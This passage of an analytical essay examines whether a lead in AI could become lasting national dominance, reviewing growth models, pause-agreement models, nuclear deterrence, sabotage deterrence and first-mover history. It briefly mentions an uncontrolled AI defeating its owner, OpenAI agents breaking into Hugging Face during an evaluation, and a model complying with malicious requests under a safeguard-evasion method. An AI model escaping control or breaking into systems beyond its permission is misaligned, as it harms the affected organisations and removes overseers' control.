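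Sytsma follows three gaps between a leading and a following bloc. The technology gap, *x*, is how much better the leader's AI and other production technology are. The deployment gap, *z*, is how much more AI labour the leader has at work in its economy. The hardware gap, *h*, is how many more chips, data centres and power supplies the leader has for running AI. He measures each gap in logarithms, so 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has about twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much.

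Once the leader's initial head start has faded, the gaps change as follows, in slightly simplified notation:

- d*x*/d*t* = *ax* + *βz*
- d*z*/d*t* = *ρx* + *bz* − *τ* × (the amount by which *z* exceeds *h*, if it does)
- d*h*/d*t* = *μy* + *ch*

Here *y* is the income gap, which equals *x* + *z* when investment responds quickly and hardware is plentiful. If the leader wants to deploy more AI than its hardware can run, only the AI it can run counts towards learning and income.

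| Term | What it stands for | Range in the simulations | Basis for the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *a* | Effect of a technology lead on its own growth: negative if copying wears it down, positive if better AI builds better AI faster than others copy it | −0.30 to 0.50 | How fast research loses its value; estimates of an intelligence explosion |
| *β* | Learning from deployment, as AI in use generates data and experience that improve it | 0 to 1 | None |
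| *ρ* | Deployment from quality, as better AI is worth using in more places | 0 to 1 | None |
| *b* | Fading of a deployment lead as others adopt AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 | The spread of smartphones |
| *τ* | How strongly a hardware shortage holds back deployment | 0.1 to 0.9 | None |
| *μ* | Investment of extra income in hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 | AI infrastructure spending of 0.3 to 10 per cent of GDP |
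| *c* | Fading of a hardware lead as others build | −0.37 to −0.10 | Construction times for chip factories and data centres |

Suppose first that hardware is plentiful and *a* is negative, so there is no intelligence explosion. Better AI leads to wider deployment, which teaches developers how to improve the AI further. Sytsma calls this loop the development flywheel. Copying and adoption by others shrink both gaps. The lead explodes if *βρ* > *ab*, that is, if the product of the two feedbacks is greater than the product of the two decay rates.

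If technology and deployment both have decay rates of 0.2 a year, the lead grows only when the product of the two feedbacks exceeds 0.04, the product of the decay rates. When the feedbacks are equal, each must therefore exceed 0.2. If both are 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the follower catches up, though the feedback slows the lead's decline from a rate of 0.2 a year to 0.1. If both are 0.9, their product is 0.81 and the logarithmic gaps grow at a rate of 0.7 a year, doubling about every year. A leader about 10 per cent ahead in both technology and deployment would then have 100 times the follower's income in four and a half years.

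In practice, the flywheel would soon run short of chips, which would limit how much AI the leader can deploy. The lead then explodes only if extra income buys hardware quickly enough, and the condition becomes *βμ* > *a*(*c* + *μ*). With learning from deployment at 0.9 and decay rates of 0.2 for technology and hardware, *μ* must exceed about 0.036, or roughly 3.6 per cent of GDP spent on AI infrastructure. Sytsma bases his lower bound of 0.3 per cent on worldwide spending on cloud infrastructure in late 2025, and at that rate the same lead would fade. At his upper bound of 10 per cent, comparable to a wartime effort, the lead would explode, but the logarithmic gap would take about four and a half years to double instead of one. He calls this route the hardware moat, because a chip shortage that slows the leader can also keep a poorer follower out.

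### What the simulations found

Since nobody knows the true values, Sytsma ran the model 4,000 times with values drawn at random from these ranges. He varied the leader's head start from 3 to 24 months and ran each case with fast and slow investment. The gaps closed in about 20 per cent of runs, and this share hardly changed with the head start. Between 39 and 62 per cent of runs reached a 100-fold income gap within 20 years, depending on the head start and the speed of investment. To open a gap that large in 20 years, the leader must grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower.

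The remaining runs are mathematically unstable, but after 20 years the leader's income in them was on average only about 30 per cent higher than the follower's. So the roughly 80 per cent of runs that Sytsma found to diverge include many in which a follower might hardly notice that it was losing.

Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 96 per cent had an intelligence explosion, which Sytsma defines as a positive value of *a*. The hardware moat accounted for 80 of the others, and the flywheel alone accounted for two. In his summary for a general audience, also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, he puts the median time to a 100-fold gap at about 10 years with an intelligence explosion and 14.5 years without one.

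Sytsma then asked whether the follower could still respond once the leader's income was five times its own. One response, "full-stack denial", slows the leader's AI research and hardware build-up. The other, "ecosystem containment", limits how widely other countries use the leader's AI.

| Follower's response at a five-fold income gap | 100-fold gap avoided, with an intelligence explosion | 100-fold gap avoided, without one |
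|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3% | 30% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6% | 68% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 12% | 93% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 1% | 19% |

Interventions work mainly when there is no intelligence explosion, because they weaken the feedback loops through deployment and investment but leave most of the self-feedback in research intact. Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. That fits the runs with an explosion, where strong denial that starts early works about a quarter of the time. In runs without one, force seems to matter at least as much as timing, since tripling the strength of denial at the same five-fold gap raises its success from 30 to 93 per cent. The simulations don't explain how a follower with a fifth of the leader's income could restrict the leader's supply of chips.

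### How much of the result comes from the assumptions

The range for *a* is the most influential choice in the model. Sytsma draws *a* evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so it is positive in about 62 per cent of runs. All of those runs diverge, whatever the other values are, because nothing else in the model is strong enough to restore balance. In total, 80 per cent of runs diverge, and most of them do so because of the range assumed for *a*.

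Reweighting the runs roughly corrects for this choice. An even draw gives about 2,500 runs with an intelligence explosion and 1,500 without. A 100-fold gap appears in about 78 per cent of the first group and 5 per cent of the second. Someone who thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that *a* is positive should therefore expect a 100-fold gap about 13 per cent of the time, rising to about 27 per cent for someone who puts that chance at 30 per cent. Sytsma presents his results as a map of possible outcomes rather than a forecast, and the shares of runs are not probabilities of real outcomes.

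*a* is positive only if a technology lead makes the leader improve faster than the follower, even after accounting for what the follower copies. AI that speeds up AI research is not enough, because *a* is zero if both blocs improve at the same steady exponential rate. Sytsma's upper bound of 0.5 is based on a guess that the leader would keep a quarter of its extra speed despite copying.

Sytsma also seems to mix up two quantities in setting that bound. He starts with estimates of how much faster a leader's software would improve if AI did the research, and calculates that the leader's technology would pull away by about 0.5 logarithmic units a year. At that rate, the leader would be about 150 times ahead after 10 years. But he then uses 0.5 as the rate at which the logarithmic gap itself compounds, which would put a leader that started 28 per cent ahead about 10¹⁶ times ahead after 10 years.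 The estimates he cites don't support a gap anywhere near that large, so the runs with strong explosions are far more explosive than their stated basis justifies.

The equations allow such numbers because copying always closes the same fraction of the gap, however large it gets. In a footnote, Sytsma says that if catch-up strengthened as the gap grew, fewer cases would diverge and the rest would settle at "a very large, but finite, gap". The size of that gap depends on how quickly catch-up strengthens. Suppose a technology lead reinforces itself at a rate of 0.1, and each unit of the logarithmic gap reduces that rate by 0.02. Leaving deployment aside, the gap settles at 5 units, which puts the leader about 150 times ahead. If each unit reduces the rate by 0.05, the gap settles at 2 units, and the leader is about seven times ahead. There is reason to expect some strengthening, since a follower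 that is far behind has more to copy and more to gain from copying.

The ranges for the two feedbacks in the flywheel also matter. At the middle of the ranges, with *a* negative, the feedbacks multiply to 0.25 and the decay rates to about 0.03, so the flywheel condition holds easily. The flywheel produced only two of the 100-fold gaps because leaders in the simulations ran short of hardware first. Sytsma had no data on either feedback and chose the range from 0 to 1 to cover everything from no effect to a dominant one. His claim that AI could produce lasting dominance without an intelligence explosion is correct within the model, but whether this could happen in practice depends on numbers that nobody has measured.

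Other simplifications have less predictable effects. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in every job and that its owners keep control of it. When an appendix relaxes the first assumption, dominance remains possible but may take longer. The model has only two blocs, so no third country can trade or ally with the follower. Higher income also doesn't necessarily bring power over other countries. In the exchange posted below *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world*, Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment pointed out to Davidson that the United States still can't dominate North Korea, even though its economy is already about 1,000 times as large.

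### A follower that lives on copying

Neither model establishes how fast a follower copies. Copying is central to *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a November working paper about agreements to pause AI development. Gan models progress from AI that can do all the programming in AI research to AI that outperforms the best human experts in every field. At full speed, the leader makes this progress in 18 months. The follower starts six months behind and advances through its own research and through copying, which closes a fixed fraction of the gap every month.

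In Gan's baseline, 81 per cent of the follower's initial progress comes from copying. If the leader stops, a follower that is six months behind at its initial speed therefore needs about 12 months to catch up. For example, a follower might be 30 units behind and gain 1 unit a month from its own research. Copying closes 13 per cent of the gap each month, which at first adds another 3.9 units. The six-month lag is the 30-unit gap divided by this initial speed of 4.9 units a month. Catching up takes longer because, once the leader stops, there is less to copy each month and the follower's speed falls towards 1 unit a month. Gan's formula for the catch-up time in this simplified case is *T* = ln(1 + *u*)/*δ*, where *δ* is the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month and *u* is the initial ratio of copying to own research. With these numbers, *T* is ln(4.9)/0.13, or about 12 months.

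By the same arithmetic, a leader can slow to the pace of the follower's own research, 1 unit a month in this example, without being overtaken, because a follower that catches up has nothing left to copy. At that pace, the gap would shrink almost to nothing. At 2 units a month, it would settle at about 8 units instead of 30. In the full model, Gan finds that the leader keeps its lead if it spends about 0.85 per cent of its compute on capability research, compared with 50 per cent at full speed.

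These results make a leader look more secure than a six-month lag suggests, but they depend on the follower's own research being slow. In Gan's baseline, it moves at only 13 per cent of the leader's speed at the same date and level of capability. A follower with the same six-month lag but as much compute as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months if the leader stopped, even without copying anything. It would take less than six months because compute keeps growing, so the follower would have more of it than the leader had at the same stage.

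Compute growth also shortens a lead in time during an agreed pause. If both sides stop, the capability gap stays the same, but both keep acquiring chips, so a follower that secretly restarted later could catch up faster. In Gan's example, it would need 12 months if it restarted at the beginning of the pause, but 5.7 months if it restarted after two years.

Gan also compares ways of lengthening the lead. Halving the rate of copying, for instance through better security, raises the catch-up time from 12 months to 14.9. Slowing the follower's own research by a quarter, as chip controls might, raises it to 13.5 months, and halving the growth of the follower's research capacity raises it to 13.3. None of these comes close to making the lead permanent, and Gan doesn't estimate what they would cost.

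A leader that is overtaken could still reach expert-level AI first. Gan considers a follower that secretly advances and overtakes the leader while the leader pauses for three years. The leader then restarts and still gets there first, in month 39.6, because the follower can no longer copy and its own research is slow. Whether the temporary lead matters depends on what the follower could do with it, which Gan's equations for research and copying don't determine.

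Gan's most encouraging results depend on the assumption that finishing first is decisive. If the leader pauses for 12 months to do safety research while the follower races, the calculated chance of a catastrophe falls from 80 per cent to 29 per cent. But this calculation treats all danger as over once the first country finishes, for example because that country stops the other. If both countries continue until each has finished, the same pause lowers the chance only from 99 per cent to 94 per cent. The model includes no mechanism that would enable the first country to stop the other.

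Most of the inputs are also illustrative. The 18-month takeoff and the risk of disaster at full speed come from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, which offers them "for the sake of example". Gan takes the six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time from the same group. He infers from these, rather than from measurements of any country's copying, that copying supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. With the same catch-up time, the simplified formula gives 94 per cent for a four-month lag and 58 per cent for an eight-month lag.

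### Putting the models together

Copying is much faster in Gan's model than in Sytsma's. In Gan's full baseline, it closes about 10.6 per cent of the capability gap each month, equivalent to a decay rate of nearly 1.3 a year, while the fastest rate Sytsma allows is 0.30. This difference is large enough to change the outcome, although the two rates aren't strictly comparable, because Gan models the most advanced AI systems and Sytsma models the technology of a whole economy, which includes factories and skills that take longer to copy.

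In Sytsma's flywheel, if deployment and technology both decay at a rate of 0.2, an explosion requires feedbacks of 0.2 each. Replacing the technology decay rate with Gan's figure raises that requirement to about 0.5 each. If a hardware lead also fades at 0.2 a year, the hardware moat then fails completely, and the follower would catch up even if the leader invested 10 per cent of GDP and learned from deployment at the highest rate Sytsma considers. The remaining routes to dominance in his model are an intelligence explosion or a very strong flywheel with plenty of chips.

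*Modeling AI-Driven Production and Competitiveness* (2025) simulates the United States and China, and its result depends on what produces growth. As long as AI mainly helps people work, the United States keeps a stable lead because it has better computing infrastructure and more mature technology. Once AI agents become producers in their own right, their number and abilities matter most, and China narrows the gap in output and under some conditions overtakes the United States. In Davidson's and Sytsma's models, by contrast, this change from AI as a tool to AI as a workforce is the point at which a leader may pull away.

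We can't use these models to determine which country would be right to expect a lasting lead, but they identify what to measure. We can already observe how quickly followers match a new capability, how much developers learn from having their systems in use, and what share of national income goes into chips and data centres. The most important measure is how fast a lead in AI research compounds compared with how fast rivals can copy it. This is harder to observe because AI has been doing much of its own research for only a few months.

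## What a lead can be turned into

North Korea can resist a much richer United States because it has nuclear weapons, and China and Russia have far more. Whether better AI gives the leader power over its rivals therefore depends first on whether the AI can defeat a nuclear deterrent, and then on what the leader can do without defeating one.

A nuclear power deters attack through its second-strike capability, the ability to absorb a nuclear attack and still launch a devastating one in return. Nikita Lalwani, a former White House technology official, and Sam Winter-Levy said on the 80,000 Hours podcast in March 2026 that when two countries both have a secure second strike, the outcome of a dispute depends less on wealth or weapons than on which country cares more and will take the greater risk. The American economy is about 15 times the size of Russia's, yet the United States has limited leverage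 over Russia on matters Russians consider vital.

An attacker could take away a rival's second strike in three ways. It could destroy every weapon at once, which strategists call a "splendid first strike". It could disable the networks that carry launch orders. Or it could build missile defences good enough to stop whatever survived. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to provide the means for all three, including sensors that find the weapons, swarms of tiny drones that disable them, superhuman hacking, and robot factories that build thousands of interceptors for each enemy missile.

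### Finding every weapon

Submarines are the hardest targets. Seawater blocks radar, and only low-frequency sound travels far through it, so a navy has to listen for a very quiet vessel in a vast and noisy ocean. Nuclear submarines sometimes collide because neither crew has noticed the other. AI might help navies find submarines by combining faint signals from sonar, magnetic sensors, satellites and underwater drones.

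In *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, Pimpale (2026) makes the fullest recent case that a lead in AI could weaken a rival's nuclear deterrent. He imagines a large fleet of radar satellites that detect the wakes of moving submarines, and laser satellites that detect even stationary ones at depths up to 200 metres in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines the satellites found.

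An attacker would have to find every submarine, since a single one may carry as many as 200 warheads. If a rival has ten at sea and the attacker has an independent 99 per cent chance of sinking each, at least one escapes about 10 per cent of the time. The rival can also jam sensors or play recordings of submarine noise through underwater loudspeakers. Winter-Levy cites the researcher Tom Stefanick, who expects missile submarines to remain reliable for at least another 20 years.

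Mobile launchers, the missile-carrying trucks that China and Russia use, look more exposed. AI is well suited to spotting trucks in satellite images, which could greatly shrink the area an attacker has to search and bombard. But the defender has cheap countermeasures, such as netting over roads, decoy trucks and faster driving, none of which requires AI as good as the attacker's. AI may even favour the side that hides. Perry World House's *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence* summarizes RAND scholar Edward Geist's view that AI will improve military deception and act as a "fog of war machine".

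### The price of an interceptor

Missile defence has failed mainly because of cost. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a rival can defeat the defence by building more missiles. Pimpale expects that by the mid-2030s AI could do most of the intellectual work of designing and making military hardware, cutting the leader's costs by an order of magnitude while the follower's stay the same. In his example, the leader's interceptors would then cost $100,000 each, so it could buy ten for the price of one of the rival's $1 million missiles.

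That example requires a hundredfold cut. The tenfold cut he forecasts would bring the interceptor down to $1 million, the same price as the missile. Judging by his own figures, the saving would be even smaller. At the two rocket companies whose accounts he examines, research and development takes 28 to 48 per cent of spending, and overheads such as finance and legal work another 21 to 22 per cent. The remaining 31 to 51 per cent covers production and launches, including materials and technicians' labour. If AI did all the research and office work for nothing and production costs didn't change, total costs would fall by a factor of two to three, and the interceptor would still cost $3 million to $5 million.

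Some production costs would fall too. Pimpale notes that a star tracker, the sensor that measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost more than $100,000 although its parts may be worth only a few thousand. Most of the price comes from design and testing spread over very few units. Robotics, which his forecast leaves out, could cut costs further. A leader with 100 times the follower's income, as in many of Sytsma's simulations, could afford to spend $10 for every $1 the follower spends. An economic lead of that size might defeat a deterrent even if AI never made interceptors cheap.

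But building such a defence would take years, and rivals would see it happening. Winter-Levy says the United States is discussing a system that might cost $3.5 trillion over 20 years and might stop North Korea's missiles, but not Russia's. Attackers can add decoys, which often cost much less than interceptors, or use weapons other than missiles. Russia, for example, is developing a nuclear-powered torpedo that can supposedly travel thousands of miles.

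### Cutting off the order to fire

A cyberattack needs no new factories or satellites, and Winter-Levy considers it the most plausible way for AI to weaken command networks, as well as the hardest to assess. The American command network has more than 150 separate systems, with much deliberate duplication. Some countries' command bunkers lie about 700 metres underground, where they could survive a direct nuclear hit. A cyberattack might still delay a response long enough to help with the rest of a first strike, but the attacker can't test it on the real network without appearing to start a war.

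Silencing a government might not prevent retaliation. British submarine commanders carry a sealed letter from the prime minister, which may tell them to fire if they conclude that the country has been destroyed. The Soviet Union built a system called Dead Hand to launch a response automatically if its leaders were dead.

Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, add that nuclear weapons themselves aren't connected to any network and can run on 1950s technology. A frightened government could also let more officers order a launch, or build its own dead-hand system. These measures would make the deterrent harder to disable but an accidental nuclear war more likely.

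### How sure an attacker would have to be

A formula in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) gives the point at which a first strike becomes worthwhile. If π is the chance that the strike disarms the rival, *D* the damage from retaliation if it fails, and *I* the up-front cost, the prize must be worth at least

*V* = (*I* + (1 − *π*)*D*) / *π*

Suppose *D*, the damage at stake, is 100 and *I* is 1. At a 50 per cent chance of success, the prize must be worth 102. At 90 per cent it must be worth only about 12, and at 99 per cent about 2. AI could therefore make a first strike much more tempting well before success was certain.

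*Strategic Preemption* contrasts this with a race to AGI, where the loser supposedly has no second strike and so nothing restrains the winner. But the model assumes that AGI brings absolute domination in every domain, which would have to include the loser's nuclear forces. If the loser's submarines survive, the loser can still retaliate and *D* still applies.

Strategists also disagree about how much retaliation a government would accept. The dominant academic view is that destroying 90 per cent of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons would achieve little, because the remaining 10 per cent would still devastate the United States. American policy has long followed another view, "damage limitation", in which losing two cities is very different from losing 20. On that view, AI could strengthen American threats even if it didn't make a perfect strike possible. But a president would still have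 to trust that an untested system had found every weapon. The United States got nuclear weapons first and didn't use that advantage to attack the Soviet Union.

Most of these doubts assume that the defender has time to respond. Winter-Levy accepts that if AI progress turns into military advantage faster than rivals can adapt, there could be dangerous periods of vulnerability. *Preserving security in a world with powerful AI* (2025) warns that strategic defence systems generally take a very long time to change. *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike*, a forum post, argues that deterrence has lasted because technology advanced slowly enough for rivals to keep reinforcing it. Better analysis of data that a country already collects would be especially dangerous, because rivals might not notice the breakthrough. The attacker's military would still have to test the system, plan around it and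 rehearse an operation with thousands of steps.

The published analyses give good reasons to expect deterrence to survive gradual progress, but much weaker reasons to expect it to survive an intelligence explosion that gives one side years of progress in a few months. In that case, I would worry more about intelligence analysis and cyberattack than about missile defence, because the first two require the least construction.

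Fear of losing a deterrent could do harm long before anyone can defeat one. Horowitz (2026) argues that countries that are more confident in their second strike are less likely to use AI in ways that speed up escalation. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that automated launch decisions might appeal to weaker states that are losing ground, although it allows that AI could also make such decisions more rational.

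### Power short of domination

A leader could gain a great deal without disabling its rivals' nuclear weapons. Nuclear powers rarely threaten to use them over a third country, because the stakes don't justify the risk. America's nuclear weapons didn't stop Russia from invading Ukraine. Goldstein and Salib conclude that a country with a large lead in AGI could win proxy wars, and might start more of them. If the United States lost the race, it would lose what they call "the power to police the globe". It could probably still deter an invasion of its own territory but not, for instance, Chinese expansion in the South China Sea.

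Anthropic expects new military abilities in areas such as autonomous targeting to reach the field in "weeks, not years". That may be right for software that runs on equipment an army already has. But Jeffrey Ding and Allan Dafoe, whom Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum cite, argue from history that military strength depends mainly on having large numbers of the most important weapons, and AI can't supply those without factories. Superior technology may also not be enough to control a population, as the United States found in Vietnam and Afghanistan.

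### Racing for a decisive prize

If AI did make it possible to defeat a nuclear deterrent, rivals would have a strong reason to act before the leader could use that ability. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) bases its case against racing on this point. It accepts what supporters of a race usually assume, that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this and care most about their own survival. It argues that these assumptions make the race self-defeating.

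A nuclear-armed follower that expects to lose its deterrent has reason to attack the leader's data centres and chip factories first. It might choose a cyberattack or a limited conventional strike, hoping that the leader would not answer with nuclear weapons. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about an AI race in which the players who fell behind regularly went to war. A follower with spies in the leader's project keeps up by stealing the research, and secrecy that shuts the spies out gives it more reason to use force.

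They see only three ways for the leader to avoid a serious risk of war. The follower might not understand what is at stake, but then it isn't racing, so the leader doesn't need to race either. The leader might hide its progress, which is unlikely given the power, chips and people involved. Or the follower might think it can still win, which requires a race so close that the leader has no time to spare for safety.

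A leader that escaped war would face two more dangers. An advantage large enough to be decisive probably requires very rapid progress, which leaves little time to learn how to control the system. An uncontrolled AI that can defeat every other army can also defeat its owner's. If the leader keeps control, the few people in charge of the AI will have the same advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, which could defeat a democracy's purpose in seeking the lead.

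Katzke and Futerman therefore replace the prisoner's dilemma with what they call a trust dilemma. Each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Racing is still the best response to a rival that races, but no longer to one that holds back. With these payoffs, a country should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than one-in-nine likely to do the same. The threshold is this low because they give winning alone a low value. If the lone racer got 9 instead of 2, the threshold would be one in two.

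They also describe a case in which a self-interested country would race. Suppose it sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if it holds back. If it considers the two outcomes equally bad, it goes ahead. Their proposal therefore depends on each country being able to verify the other's restraint.

Their prediction of a pre-emptive attack is less certain than the rest. Winter-Levy observes that governments know what nuclear war looks like but can't be sure how bad it would be if a rival won the AI race. A cautious follower might accept that uncertainty rather than bomb a nuclear power's data centres. But a leader can't count on its rival being cautious, and the more convincingly the leader promises to dominate, the less reason the rival has to wait.

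### Sabotage as a deterrent

*Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) proposes turning this danger into a source of stability. Under Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), any country that makes an aggressive bid for sole control of advanced AI can expect its rivals to sabotage the project. The name deliberately recalls mutual assured destruction. If each side knows that the other can and will sabotage such a bid, neither gains by making one.

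AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* says that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) relies on communication and verification between rivals, effective sabotage, data centres in rural areas where an attack wouldn't kill civilians, and each side's ability to see what the other is doing. The article argues that MAIM's creators underestimate how hard the last of these is. Chips and data centres are fairly easy to see, but better algorithms could produce a large advance without visibly changing the data centre. A country that misjudges its rival's progress might attack a harmless project or wait until sabotage no longer helps.

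*Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes an older proposal for an international agreement whose members would be willing to bomb a rogue data centre. Like MAIM, the proposal assumes that countries can recognize dangerous progress in time and that stopping it prevents smarter-than-human AI. Pimpale similarly thinks that sabotage works only early, because once the lead is large enough, the leader has already trained the AI that matters. A leader could also store copies of the weights in several places. Wildeford is also sceptical in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*.

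Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that no superpower would let a rival turn an AI lead into an insurmountable advantage. They argue that threats of sabotage are therefore likely whether or not anyone plans for them, and their proposal aims to make those threats less dangerous. I find the argument more convincing that rivals will interfere than that the result will be stable. If rivals do interfere, a leader can't assume it will have time to turn a growing lead into a decisive one, even if its technology would eventually be good enough.

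### Mythos Preview: a lead spent on defence

In cybersecurity, an AI developer has already used a lead on a small scale to help defenders. In April 2026, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected partners. The model can find and combine software vulnerabilities without human help. The arrangement, called Project Glasswing, gave defenders a chance to find and fix flaws before attackers had a similar tool.

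Anthropic reported in May that the Firefox web browser's developers had fixed almost 20 times as many security bugs in the previous month as in an average month of 2025. It also quoted a Chinese cybersecurity analyst who wrote that China was "still sharpening our swords" while the other side had suddenly acquired an automatic weapon. Anthropic argues that if a Chinese developer had been first to build a model that could find such bugs, the Chinese government could have used it to get further into American infrastructure.

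Other developers' models soon showed strong hacking abilities too. In July 2026, about three months after the limited release of Mythos Preview, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a cybersecurity evaluation. METR, an independent evaluator, investigated the incident in August. Among open-weight models, the clearest example was Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot. The Next Web reported in October that Moonshot had removed cyberattack material from the model's training, which lowered its score on a hacking test from 90.5 to 81 per cent. Its predecessor had scored 33 per cent. Anyone could download Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights from 4 November, about seven months after the release of Mythos Preview.

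Neither event involved a direct comparison with Mythos Preview, so they date the end of its lead only roughly. They suggest that defenders had a few months before another leading developer had agents capable of a serious break-in, and perhaps about six months before a strong hacking model was free to download.

A bug that Firefox fixed in April stays fixed after everyone else has caught up, so even a lead of a few months can have lasting benefits. Those benefits go mainly to organisations with early access and to people who install the updates. The number of fixes doesn't show how many attacks they prevented, since attackers might never have found some of the bugs. The effect on the balance of power was modest. American software became harder to attack, but no rival lost the ability to defend itself or to develop the same kind of model.

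### Buying time, and spending it

The more modest case for leading is that even a temporary advantage gives developers time for safety work. Anthropic adds that governments in a close race may hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind, and that Chinese developers take fewer precautions. Only three of the 13 leading Chinese developers had published any safety evaluations as of last year. In an American government test using a common method of getting round safeguards, a DeepSeek model complied with 94 per cent of openly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models. These numbers support concern about who leads, but they don't show that a leader will use its extra time well.

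In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor at Peking University, argues against a related policy of dropping safety rules to get ahead. That policy makes sense only if the lead lasts, if the rules would have slowed development enough to matter, and if being first improves security more than haste harms it. Abiri rejects all three. Because rivals catch up within months, he argues, a country that gives up oversight accepts permanent risks for temporary benefits. Rules needn't slow development much either, and China has them too. A mandatory security assessment there delayed Baidu's chatbot ERNIE Bot by about six months.

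Abiri and Anthropic disagree less than this suggests. Anthropic wants to lengthen the lead mainly by slowing the follower, which doesn't require American companies to skip safety work. Abiri allows that a year of superiority might justify the sacrifice if it brought decisive benefits, such as secure infrastructure. Mythos Preview brought a little of that security because Anthropic limited its release. This is evidence that a short lead is useful, but it doesn't support deregulation.

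Using a lead to bargain is more difficult. Aschenbrenner proposes that once it is clear that the United States will win, it should offer China a share of the benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for safety rules and an end to the race. Amadori and colleagues quote his hope that this would avoid a "feverish standoff" or last-ditch sabotage. But Katzke and Futerman expect China to consider an attack at that same moment, when it sees that it can't win. The offer would have to come early enough, and be believable enough, for China to prefer it to attacking. A smaller lead is less frightening but gives the other side less reason to make concessions.

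A lead also provides extra time only if somebody slows down. On 30 November 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment (making AI systems act as their developers intend). He said no incident had prompted the decision. Smaller-scale research continued. As an experiment, Anthropic would also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making AI more capable.

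The AI Futures Project estimated that the six-week training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, or about 5 to 7 per cent of the delay. If American companies are six months ahead of Chinese ones, the low end of Amodei's estimate, those two to three days use up between 1 and 2 per cent of the national lead. The delay may still be worthwhile for Anthropic's own model, because it gives the company six more weeks to work on security and alignment before the main training starts. But it gives the rest of the world little extra time to prepare.

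Anthropic could lose more by waiting, because its closest competitors are other American companies, which can keep training in the meantime. It may lose ground to them even though the American lead over China hardly changes. The leading American companies would all have to slow down together to turn several months of that lead into several months of safety work.

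## The historical record of technological leads

Business researchers and historians have studied many earlier technological leads. They have enough company cases to count how often being first is an advantage, although a company that loses a market doesn't usually lose its independence too. National cases are much rarer, but their stakes are closer to those in the AI forecast.

### What being first is worth to a company

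In the 1970s and early 1980s, business schools and consultants taught that the first company into a market would usually win it. UCLA Anderson Review's *How First-Mover Advantage, Once Unquestioned, Lost Its Grip* credits the scholars Marvin Lieberman and David Montgomery with doing most to unsettle that belief. Their *First Movers Advantages* (1988) identified three mechanisms that could produce such an advantage. A pioneer may keep a technological lead, through patents or through experience that lowers its costs. It may take scarce assets, such as raw materials or good locations, before rivals can. Its customers may also face switching costs, such as retraining staff. Lieberman and Montgomery later added network effects, which make a product more useful as more people use it.

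Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) suggest in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* that an early leader in AI could acquire hardware, data or researchers before they become scarce. They also accept that AI may have no first-mover advantage, because followers can build on the leader's research and know more about the market when they enter it.

Copying an innovation often costs less than developing it. *First-mover/pioneer strategies* (Lieberman and Montgomery, 2012) cites research by Edwin Mansfield, who found that imitators could duplicate patented innovations for about 65 per cent of the pioneer's costs and had duplicated 60 per cent of them within four years. Rivals have also become quicker to enter new markets. Across 46 major innovations, the average time before a competitor entered fell from nearly 33 years around 1900 to 3.4 years for products introduced between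 1967 and 1986.

In *Pioneer Advantage*, the best-known count of what happened to pioneers, Golder and Tellis (1993) studied about 500 brands in 50 product categories, from chewing gum to video recorders. They used books and articles written while each market was young instead of asking companies about their own past. They could identify the first company to sell the product in 36 of the categories. Of those 36 pioneers, 17 had stopped selling under their original brand, and only four still led the market. In the categories that began after the Second World War, the median pioneer led for five years.

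Golder and Tellis compared the pioneers with "early leaders", the companies that had the largest market share when sales began to grow quickly. On average, the early leaders entered the market 13 years after the pioneers.

| Outcome in the 36 categories | Pioneers | Early leaders |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped selling under the original brand | 47% | 8% |
| Average market share | 10% | 28% |
| Still the market leader | 11% | 53% |

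Golder and Tellis think the early leaders did well because they spotted an opportunity and committed large resources to it. But the comparison favours these companies because they qualified as early leaders only after they had succeeded. Their results therefore don't show how well a company can expect to do if it chooses to enter a market late.

### Why earlier studies found a larger advantage

Before Golder and Tellis, most studies found that pioneers held about 30 per cent of their markets. Many of these studies used PIMS, a database in which businesses described their own histories. It included only surviving businesses, and 52 per cent of them called themselves pioneers, sometimes several in the same market.

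When Golder and Tellis leave out the pioneers that failed, the pioneers' average market share rises from 10 to 19 per cent, which closes about half of the gap with the earlier studies. They attribute the rest mainly to successful latecomers that people had mistaken for pioneers. In the 1960s, for example, a financial magazine described Howard Johnson's as the "pioneer in restaurant franchising" and the most fabulous success story among restaurant chains. A modern reader would probably think that description referred to McDonald's.

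The results depend partly on how each market is defined. Golder and Tellis treat Xerox as a latecomer to copying machines, since 3M had sold a copier nine years earlier. Lieberman and Montgomery object that 3M's machine needed coated paper and that Xerox was the pioneer in plain-paper copying. A similar problem arises in AI, where a company can be first with a chatbot and late with a coding agent.

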